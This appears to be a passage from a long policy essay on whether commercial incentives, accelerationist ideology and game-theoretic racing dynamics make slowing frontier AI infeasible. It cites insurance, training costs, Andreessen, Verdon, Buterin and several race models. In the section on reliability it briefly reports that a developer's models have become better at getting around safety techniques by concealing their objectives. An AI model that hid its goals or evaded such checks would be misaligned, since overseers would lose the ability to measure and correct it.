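Insurers could, in principle, charge for a risk before anything goes wrong. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, explains the idea with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but isn't rewarded for it. An insurer that covers most of the street benefits from that protection, so it has reason to press every owner to take precautions. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers and many of their customers might demand safeguards that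 no single developer would pay for.

This works only for losses that an insurer can cover. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could pay. In the example of the $20 trillion disaster, most of the loss would still fall on uninsured people.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of insurance policy terms that exclude AI. A firm that cannot insure itself against an AI agent's mistakes may decide not to use it, and the developer loses a sale. These exclusions may not last. Semafor reports that insurers had similar trouble with cyberattacks in the 2010s and took massive losses, then adapted by raising premiums, narrowing cover and modelling the risks better. Anthropic's growth suggests that the shortage of cover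 is not yet costing developers much.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which has limited the liability of American nuclear operators since 1957. This would reassure customers, but it could also reduce the already small financial pressure on developers. The effect would depend largely on whether the government attached conditions, and CSIS does pair the backstop with a system of licensed independent verifiers.

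### Reliability and the cost of training

Business customers want AI that works every time. In 2023 Yudkowsky thought language models suited tasks where an 80% success rate is enough, but not tasks that require 99.999%. Models have become much better since then, but customers now give them longer jobs, in which small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%.

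So customers pay for something close to what safety researchers want, a model that does what people intend. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns investors that safety problems can lead to legal liability, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. A developer that neglects these problems to release a model sooner may well earn less from it.

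But customers can reward only the reliability they see. Anthropic acknowledges that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may make it harder to measure how well the models are aligned. A model that works well for every customer and misbehaves only in rare circumstances will still sell. And when customers complain about mistakes, developers usually respond by building a more capable model, so demand for reliability often adds to the pressure for faster development.

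The cost of training is a more promising reason to expect that faster development will stop being profitable. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each new model costs three times as much as the last but earns only twice as much. If the first costs $10 billion and earns $50 billion, the developer makes money on that one and on the next three. The fifth would cost $810 billion and earn $800 billion, so a company interested only in profit would not train it. If costs rose fourfold each time, the fourth model would already lose money. Premise 1 depends on whether this point comes before AI is close to superintelligence.

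Anthropic's third quarter looks a little like the beginning of such a squeeze, since revenue rose by almost half and the company still slipped into an operating loss. But one quarter is weak evidence, and some of the extra compute presumably went to paying customers rather than training. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a race to build the biggest models may not make the best sales pitch, which fits the advice many businesses now get to buy cheaper models. However, developers are also counting on AI to do more of their research, which could make each further gain in capability cheaper than the last.

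### Models that customers have not finished using

Businesses may lose little from a delay to the next AI model if they have barely begun to use the ones they have. Some people argued this in 2023, after GPT-4 followed ChatGPT within four months. They thought an economy needs five to ten years to absorb such a technology, because students train for years, workers change jobs only occasionally, and contracts take time to expire. One proposal would have capped growth in the largest training runs at 58% a year. According to the proposal, GPT-4 would then have come out in March 2029, and the economy would have been no worse off.

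Delaying a model can lose much of its benefit even when firms adopt AI slowly. If firms start adapting to a model only when it comes out, a year's delay pushes all its benefits back by a year, however slowly they spread. Delay loses little only if adapting to today's models also prepares firms for later ones, so that adoption of a delayed model can catch up. Software seems closer to this case. A firm that already runs its work through one model can often switch to another with little trouble, and a latecomer can skip the older models altogether, just as many countries went straight to mobile phones without laying landlines everywhere. Delay matters more for keen users, such as programmers, who might put a better model to good use within a month and who are also among the customers most willing to pay developers.

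The size of the unused potential is hard to judge. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% of the $30 trillion market it has touted. Present models may already be able to do much of the remaining work, with businesses yet to use them for it, in which case slowing would cost little. Or most of that work may be beyond present models, in which case the next one is worth a great deal. Sales figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Tracking sales of a good model that nobody improved on for a year or two would help, but competition gives developers little chance to try this.

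AI developers can adopt a new model quickly because they can use it in their own research immediately. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. Even if most customers already had all the capability they could use for the next five years, the company would still want more capable models for its own work.

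## Accelerationism: what it claims and how far it agrees with the companies

Companies want faster AI because it is profitable, while accelerationists want it on principle. Premise 2 treats the two groups as allies. How closely they are allied depends on which rules each would accept and on what accelerationists believe, which varies more than their shared name suggests.

### From Nick Land to e/acc

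The British philosopher Nick Land is the best-known early accelerationist. His short introduction to the subject, carried by the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017), relies on the engineering distinction between negative and positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback. It turns the heating down when a room gets too warm, so the temperature stays about the same. In positive feedback, each change causes more change in the same direction. Land thinks capitalism works by positive feedback, with commerce and industry speeding each other up and nobody in control. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he writes. He finds earlier versions of the idea in Marx, who supported free trade in 1848 because he thought it would hasten revolution. He also finds them in the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who wrote in 1972 of going further into the market rather than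 withdrawing from it.

Land doesn't promise that any of this will be good for people. He also believes something close to premise 4, that acceleration leaves institutions less and less time to decide, so public debate begins "just in time to be too late". He gives no measurements to support this. Governments can still act quickly when they want to, as the US government did in June 2026 when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*).

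Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that turned Land's bleak description into a cause. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared in 2022 under the pen name Beff Jezos. The writer was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whose company Extropic designs AI hardware and has raised $14.1 million, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

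1. Matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more energy from their surroundings, a process called dissipative adaptation.
2. Life, intelligence, companies and markets are all products of this tendency.
3. The universe therefore favours futures with more intelligence, which captures more energy.
4. People should help the process along and follow "the will of the universe".

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. In a comment below the *Notes*, a reader imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body to pass to younger living things. Even if the doctor were right about this, she would still want the treatment.

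The third step has problems too. Verdon appeals to a result in physics, the fluctuation theorem, which compares a process with its exact reverse. If a process produces entropy σ (measured in units of Boltzmann's constant), it is *e*^σ times as likely as its reverse. For σ = 10, that is about 22,000 times. This helps explain why broken eggs do not reassemble themselves, but a future with AGI in 2030 is not the reverse of one with AGI in 2050. Comparing two different futures also requires knowing how easily matter can reach each of them, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the earlier date.

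Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, brought accelerationism to a much larger audience. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) lists both Land and Beff Jezos, Verdon's pseudonym, among its "patron saints". Unlike them, Andreessen believes that people will always be the masters of technology and that the machine of markets and invention "works for us". Verdon has no particular allegiance to biological life and expects intelligence to move to other materials. If AI began to displace humanity, Andreessen's stated values would give him a reason to slow it down, while Verdon's might not, and Land would presumably say that nobody could slow it down.

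### The price of delay

Andreessen's most serious argument is that people will die if AI is slowed, because AI could cure diseases and prevent accidents. He calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, so that each year of delay leads to 20 million deaths that AI would have prevented. About 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. A year's delay therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers that chance by more than a quarter of a percentage point. If Amodei is right that the chance is between 10% and 25%, a year of safety work would have to remove only a fortieth of the risk at the low end of his range, or a hundredth at the high end. Counting people not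 yet born would greatly strengthen the case for delay.

A longer delay must reduce the risk by more to be justified. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would require many years of slowing. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would lead to 200 million more deaths, so it would have to reduce the risk by at least 2.5 percentage points.

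An accelerationist can accept this arithmetic and still reject delay by arguing that the risk is close to zero or that extra time would not reduce it. Andreessen does not estimate the risk. He lists "existential risk" among the names for what he calls a campaign of demoralization against technology. This leaves open whether delay would prevent a catastrophe, which is the main question in deciding whether delay is good or bad. His claim that *any* slowing leads to deaths is also too broad, because a limit on the most capable general models could leave specialised medical AI unaffected.

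He has a better argument in economics. William Nordhaus found that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. In the earlier example, a model earned its developer $50 billion but might cause a $20 trillion disaster. If $50 billion is only 2% of the model's value, the total is $2.5 trillion, and the world gains on average as long as the chance of disaster is below 12.5%. The developer, which can lose at most $1 trillion, would stop once the chance reached 5%, so on these figures developers are too cautious.

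But a delay destroys only part of that value. If the value would have arrived evenly over twenty years, waiting a year costs the world about $125 billion, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 0.6 percentage points. And $20 trillion is far too low a figure for a disaster that kills everyone. Nordhaus's estimate makes the benefits of AI look much larger and deserves more attention from people who want to slow down, but it does not measure how much risk a year of waiting would remove.

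### Markets, regulators and mistakes

Accelerationists trust markets to find and correct mistakes, because a company that makes a bad product loses its customers and either improves or closes. Andreessen adds, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that buyers and sellers know things no central planner could.

Verdon makes a similar point with a theorem from biology that relates how fast a population's average fitness rises to how much its members vary in fitness. Suppose half of an industry grows by 10% a year and the other half not at all. The industry's growth starts at 5% and rises toward 10% as the faster half comes to make up more of the industry. If a regulator made every company grow at 5%, the industry's growth would stay at 5%.

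This works only if the failures are separate. When one restaurant poisons its customers, the others stay open and learn from it. A swarm of AI agents that took over the internet would harm people who had never bought anything from its developer, and a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn. Accelerationists can reply that regulators also make mistakes, and that these are harder to notice because everyone must follow the same rule. Andreessen's example is nuclear power. Richard Nixon wanted a thousand American plants by 2000, and Andreessen thinks failing to build them may be the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

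It is a good example of excessive caution, but it doesn't show that regulation is usually too cautious. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

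Verdon also warns against central control because a hierarchy fails if the people at the top are corrupt or if information degrades on its way up to them. A government that could stop any AI project would have a dangerous power, but AI may also concentrate power in a few companies. Sacks himself considers the frontier a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, a Chinese report of an interview with him.

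One remedy is to release models openly, so that anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run or change the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks saw this as a check on monopoly. Open release spreads power, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, which removes one way of correcting a mistake.

Accelerationists also value growth, though for different reasons. Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", and he has a point, since richer societies can afford better medicine and more help for the poor. But this justifies growth only while it keeps producing such benefits. And if AI would eventually double the size of the economy, a two-year delay would only postpone the doubling by two years. Andreessen could answer that delays tend to become permanent, as he thinks happened with nuclear power. Verdon seems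 to value the growth of intelligence for its own sake. He says there is no need to worry about highly intelligent AI with no consciousness, because evolution would favour conscious minds over it. He gives little evidence for this, and even if he is right, those conscious minds might not be human.

### Speeding up defence first

In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts much of the case for speed, including the high costs of delaying technology, but argues that AI deserves unique caution. He calls his alternative d/acc, where the *d* stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042 that people stop with air filters, pocket virus detectors and openly published vaccine recipes, without stay-at-home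 orders.

Buterin thinks e/acc has no answer to a world where attack is easier than defence. In such a world, giving everyone powerful technology leads either to catastrophe or to rule by whoever offers protection. He also rejects slowing as a general strategy, because delay does harm and whoever cheats gets ahead. He concedes that slowing can work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons.

The criticism he found most compelling was that better air filters and safer software might take decades, while AGI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. His first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, so that they have a reason to secure it.

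Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two if he became convinced that liability was not enough. Each industrial AI machine would contain a chip that let the machine run only if three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, signed an approval every week. The signatures would cover every machine or none, so the bodies could not favour one country's machines over another's. With 90% less compute, a training run that normally takes three months would take two and a half years, and with 99% less it would take 25 years.

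This is a more drastic way to slow AI than most of the pacing proposals of 2026, and it comes from someone who calls himself a techno-optimist. So a person can want faster technology in general and still want the means to stop AI. The unsolved problem is how to get every maker of large AI machines to install the chip.

### Which rules each group would accept

Groups that all want fast AGI development might still want different rules, and slowing it is easier if some support a rule that others oppose. The table compares their positions on five kinds of rule. "Probably" marks a position inferred from a group's business rather than stated publicly.

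| Group | Approval before release | Liability | Open release | Chip export controls | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists such as Sacks | Against | For | For | Against broad controls | Only if voluntary |
| Frontier developers | Anthropic for | Disputed | Divided | Anthropic for | For, if rivals join |
| Start-ups | Probably against | Probably wary | Probably for | Probably little at stake | Probably divided |
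| Chip makers such as Nvidia | Probably against | Probably little at stake | For | Against | Against |
| Open-weight developers such as Meta | Probably against | Probably wary | For | Probably divided by country | Divided |

The groups disagree most clearly over government approval. Anthropic wants mandatory testing, with a government power to block unsafe models. Sacks said in March 2026 that the company wanted developers to need Washington's permission to release models and to sell AI chips anywhere in the world. He called this "excessively heavy-handed" (MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group, published the remarks). He would rather let courts punish harm afterwards, but a large enough disaster would cause more damage than any company could pay for.

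Start-ups have their own reason to fear an approval requirement. If approval cost $10 million per model, a start-up with $50 million would spend a fifth of its money on each one, while Anthropic would earn the fee back in little more than an hour at its third-quarter rate. Investors often speak for start-ups. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to small technology companies. But Andreessen has long sat on Meta's board, as Masnick of the technology site Techdirt points out, so his interests go beyond those of start-ups.

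The companies disagree with each other about open release and chip exports. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter in support of open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Three days later Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers, but he did not ask for a ban on open models. Nvidia has an obvious interest, because people need chips to run open models and export controls reduce its sales.

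The groups divide in yet another way over pacing. Parekh adds Microsoft's Satya Nadella to the leaders who backed Amodei's call in September. Huang had dissented two days before Amodei's essay came out. At Meta, the chief AI scientist signed the employees' statement on pacing, while Mark Zuckerberg argued that giving everyone "personal superintelligence" would keep a few companies and governments from controlling the future.

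So premise 2 is right that all these groups want AI to keep improving, but wrong if it means they all oppose every restraint. Each of the main restraints has at least one rich or well-connected supporter, but each also has a rich opponent, and blocking a law is usually easier than passing one.

### Sacks's challenge to the companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often so that established companies can shut out new rivals. Sacks has accused Anthropic of this since at least October 2025, when he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the criticism "perplexing".

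After the companies endorsed pacing on 12 September 2026, Sacks told them to slow down on their own. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to suspending antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", and to any approval process that would replace product liability. He concluded, "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

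Accepting the challenge would be strong evidence that a company is sincere, because it would be giving up revenue. Refusing is much weaker evidence that it is insincere, because a developer that sincerely wants everyone to slow may keep going if it expects its rivals to pass it. Suppose that 80% of sincere developers, and every insincere one, would refuse to slow alone. Someone who was 50% sure that a developer was sincere should still be about 44% sure after it refused. Sacks also asks the two companies to agree while opposing the legal protection they say they may need to do so.

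A better test is to ask whom a proposed rule would hurt. A fixed fee for every new model would hurt start-ups most, which would support Sacks's suspicion. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would mainly hurt the companies with the most AI researchers and compute. These include Anthropic, and Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement is its core business plan. Anthropic's motives could still be mixed, and a company can lobby for a strict rule while hoping for a lenient one.

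If Sacks is right about regulatory capture, the infeasibility argument is weaker, because at least one leading company expects to profit from a rule that restrains its industry. Commercial interest would then sometimes favour restraint. Such a rule might only protect the leading companies without slowing frontier development. But campaigners have often won laws with help from businesses that stood to gain from them, and people who want to slow AI could use the same help if their rule also restrained the leaders.

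### How much difference the movement makes

Accelerationist ideas probably had little to do with the speed of AI development at first. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, the year Verdon published his notes and the year before Andreessen's manifesto. The prospect of enormous revenue already gave the companies a motive that didn't depend on accelerationist theory. Land would agree, since he calls accelerationism "simply the self-awareness of capitalism", which implies that the movement describes a process that would go on without it.

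The movement has had more influence on politics, where it gives politicians and companies reasons for speed that sound better than profit. It is easier to argue in public that people will die because of a delay than that shareholders will lose money. The movement has also had influential supporters. Sacks now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House. The voluntary accord that Trump made with the companies in September, which left them to police themselves, was close to what Sacks had asked for.

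That influence has limits. Masnick recalls that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz backed Trump in 2024 partly because of Biden's AI policy. But by June 2026 Trump's administration was restricting the most capable models, and three months later the movement could not stop the leaders of the largest AI companies from endorsing pacing. Commercial interests and ideology had led to the same position for years, but when the companies publicly changed theirs, Sacks and Huang did not follow. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

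Some people now defend pacing on accelerationist grounds. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, offers the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Clark had made a related argument in his dispute with Sacks, where he wanted to avoid the reactive, restrictive regulation that he thinks nuclear power suffered. Anyone who shares Andreessen's regret about the nuclear plants that were never built has reason to take this argument seriously, because a major AI accident could lead to rules far stricter than those Amodei is asking for.

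## Why a company or country that wants to slow may race anyway

A company can believe that AI is advancing too fast and still race, because if it slowed down alone, it would lose customers and might not make anyone safer. Governments have the same problem with rival governments. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to work out when this reasoning is right. Some players do better by racing whatever the others do. An agreement to slow down is much more likely to work with players who race only because they expect others to.

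### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to slow or race without knowing the other's decision. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, when each would have got 3 if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow would not help, since each developer would gain by breaking it.

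The table leaves out the danger. Suppose that if either developer races, both might suffer a disaster, and subtract the expected loss, *d*, from both payoffs whenever anyone races:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1 − *d*, 4 − *d* |
| A races | 4 − *d*, 1 − *d* | 2 − *d*, 2 − *d* |

If B slows, A now gets 3 from slowing and 4 − *d* from racing, so slowing is better when *d* is more than 1. Mutual slowing is then stable, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing course alone. But mutual racing is stable too, because if B races, A suffers the loss whatever it does and still prefers 2 − *d* to 1 − *d*. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

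Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. Slowing gives A an average of 3*q* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*), and racing gives it (4 − *d*)*q* + (2 − *d*)(1 − *q*). Slowing is better if *q* is greater than 1/*d*. If *d* is 1.25, A has to be more than 80% sure that B will slow, but if *d* is 5, anything over 20% is enough. If *d* is below 1, A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will slow. So even when both sides believe in a shared danger large enough to make an agreement possible, A will slow only if it trusts B enough to do the same.

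Both developers must hold this belief. If B thinks *d* is 0.2, as someone with Andreessen's view of the risk might, B will race, and if A knows this, A will race too. Convincing one company of the danger therefore achieves little until its rivals are also convinced.

Mutual racing is stable here because a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that each side suffers a further loss *f* when both race. A would then get 2 − *d* − *f* by joining B's race and 1 − *d* by staying out, so it does better by staying out if *f* is more than 1. A developer that expects a rival to build the same system a month later will think *f* is close to zero, but one that believes its own models are the most dangerous in the world has reason to think *f* is much higher.

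*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a game in which the probability of disaster, *p*, determines which outcomes are stable. Two safe players each have an expected payoff of 59. A player who cuts corners against a safe rival gets 121.6 but loses everything with probability *p*, so cutting corners is the better choice when *p* is below about 51.5%. Two reckless players expect 68(1 − *p*) each, while a safe player facing a reckless one gets only 5.4, so mutual recklessness is stable until *p* reaches about 92.1%. Between those two figures the game is a stag hunt, in which mutual safety and mutual recklessness are both stable. Above 92.1% only mutual safety is stable, because in this game a disaster harms only the player who took the risk.

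### Trading safety for speed

Developers can also choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition would push them to cut back. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

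A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*. If a team cuts *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *se*. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε, but only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

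The paper also gives formulas for two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team knows everyone's. The table applies all three formulas with μ = 2, which means the largest possible capability gap between teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows its own | If all know everyone's |
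|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams make disaster more likely here because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. With μ = 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

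More surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has good reason to take risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader knows how close the second team is and cuts its precautions when the gap is small. This seems to count against openness between AI companies, including the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants.

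But these teams choose only once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from the September 2026 calls for pacing and models two companies that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed, and disaster is possible whenever the more capable company is above it. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are stable in a middle range, and only pacing is stable when the risk is high.

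In this game, secrecy makes the agreement harder to sustain. If rivals learn of a new model only when its developer releases it, a company that breaks the agreement can build up a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, pacing then lasts only if the delay before release is short enough. So if companies can react to each other, knowing what a rival has built helps them to hold back. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so this game seems closer to their situation than one with a single irrevocable choice.

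Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because a company then gains less capability by racing instead of pacing. Suppose a company's profits grow at rate 2 with its own capability and shrink at rate 1 with its rival's. If safety advances at half of top speed, pacing becomes possible once the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) reaches 0.5. If safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed, a hazard of 0.1 is enough. But if capability is already far above the threshold, the leader would give up so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it prefers to race. Safety research and early restraint therefore make each other more useful.

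### Whether racing serves a country's own interests

The case for a national race is usually that whoever controls AGI first could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, break it into four assumptions:

1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. Controlling it while others do not gives a decisive strategic advantage, enough for complete world domination.
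3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing or probably will.

They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries each get 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because a race would increase several dangers. For example, AI that could locate nuclear submarines would threaten a country's ability to strike back after an attack, and a race would leave diplomats less time to deal with this. They also argue that slower development would help safety research, because discovering that a model is dangerous is of little use to a country that cannot stop developing it.

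They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate. Its lead might be too small, and a rival could steal its model or sabotage its data centre.

The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the strict sense. If the other country holds back, racing and restraint now both have a payoff of 3, but if the other country races, racing has a payoff of 1 and restraint has a payoff of 0. A country with these payoffs never does worse by racing and sometimes does better. However, the paper treats its numbers as a rough ranking and expects cooperation to bring further benefits. Any such benefit would make restraint the better response to restraint. The game would then be a stag hunt, in which mutual racing is still stable because neither country gains by holding back alone.

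Their stronger argument is that a country's choice affects its rival's. In the original prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, suppose B slows with probability *a* if A slows and with probability *b* if A races. A's expected payoff is then 1 + 2*a* if it slows and 2 + 2*b* if it races. Slowing is therefore better for A if it raises the probability that B slows by more than 50 percentage points. This requires B to see what A does, and A to see B's response soon enough to change course.

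In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no AGI race was under way, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems. That view is harder to defend now, because in June 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026).

### How bad a disaster must be before countries pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when two countries would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In their model, a country that pauses takes full precautions and runs no risk of catastrophe, while one that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. They base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers.

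A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C*. Losing to a rival that stays in control of its AI is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. When σ is small, even a slight lead makes a developer almost certain to win.

Let *P* be a country's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ be the boost from racing. A country pauses alongside a pausing rival if

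*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

and pauses even if its rival races if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (*e*^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

In these formulas *e* is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, not enmity. For two evenly matched countries (*P* = 0.5), they give the following thresholds:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Mutual pause is stable if *C* is above | Mutual racing is stable if *C* is below |
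|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

With everything at stake and little uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, in which each country pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Above 8.9 times, each country pauses whatever the other does. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers both thresholds. Greater uncertainty also lowers them, because a country is less willing to risk disaster for a prize it may not win.

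Human extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad as victory is good. If governments believed the risk of extinction was 15% and acted as the model assumes, they would already be pausing. Roussel and colleagues think governments' perception of the danger is rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. But a government can fund a safety institute and still think that losing to China is the greater danger.

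The model also favors a moratorium more than it appears to. When both countries pause, one of them still wins superintelligence, but more safely, and a country that pauses alone still beats an equal that races 18% of the time (at σ = 0.1). A pause in the model is therefore closer to pacing than to a ban. Suppose instead that a ban gave both countries a payoff of 0 and that a country that broke it was certain to win. That country would expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so the ban would be stable only if *C* were above about 5.7. Extinction would put *C* well above that threshold, but a government that expected a lesser disaster might not keep to a ban.

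The results also change if one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. The leader pauses even against a racing rival if *C* is above about 1.4, because it can win without taking risks. The follower joins the pause only if *C* is above about 3.6. At *C* = 2, for example, the leader pauses and the follower races. A large lead therefore makes it easier for the leader to slow down but harder to persuade the follower to join.

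### What the models cannot show

If mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable, we cannot tell from the mathematics which will happen. The outcome depends on what each player expects the others to do, and those expectations may come from the players' history, their leaders' temperaments or a conversation at a summit.

The numbers in these models also come from the people who build them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan compares three racing labs with the same labs under a common limit on the share of compute they spend on research. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common limit, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 4.1%.

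But the 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the labs race as fast as he assumed. In his model, half of what the labs normally learn about safety also comes with time and needs no dedicated compute, which favours delay. He calls the numbers illustrative. The comparison helps show how competition and shared danger combine, but it is not a forecast that coordination would cut the risk to 4%.

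Most of these models also treat a country as one player with one set of aims. In 2026 the US government, Anthropic and Nvidia wanted different things, and a president facing re-election may care more about the next two years than the next twenty. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that the two countries in their model choose only once, cannot race a little more safely, and stop competing when one of them wins.

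### How long the United States could slow down

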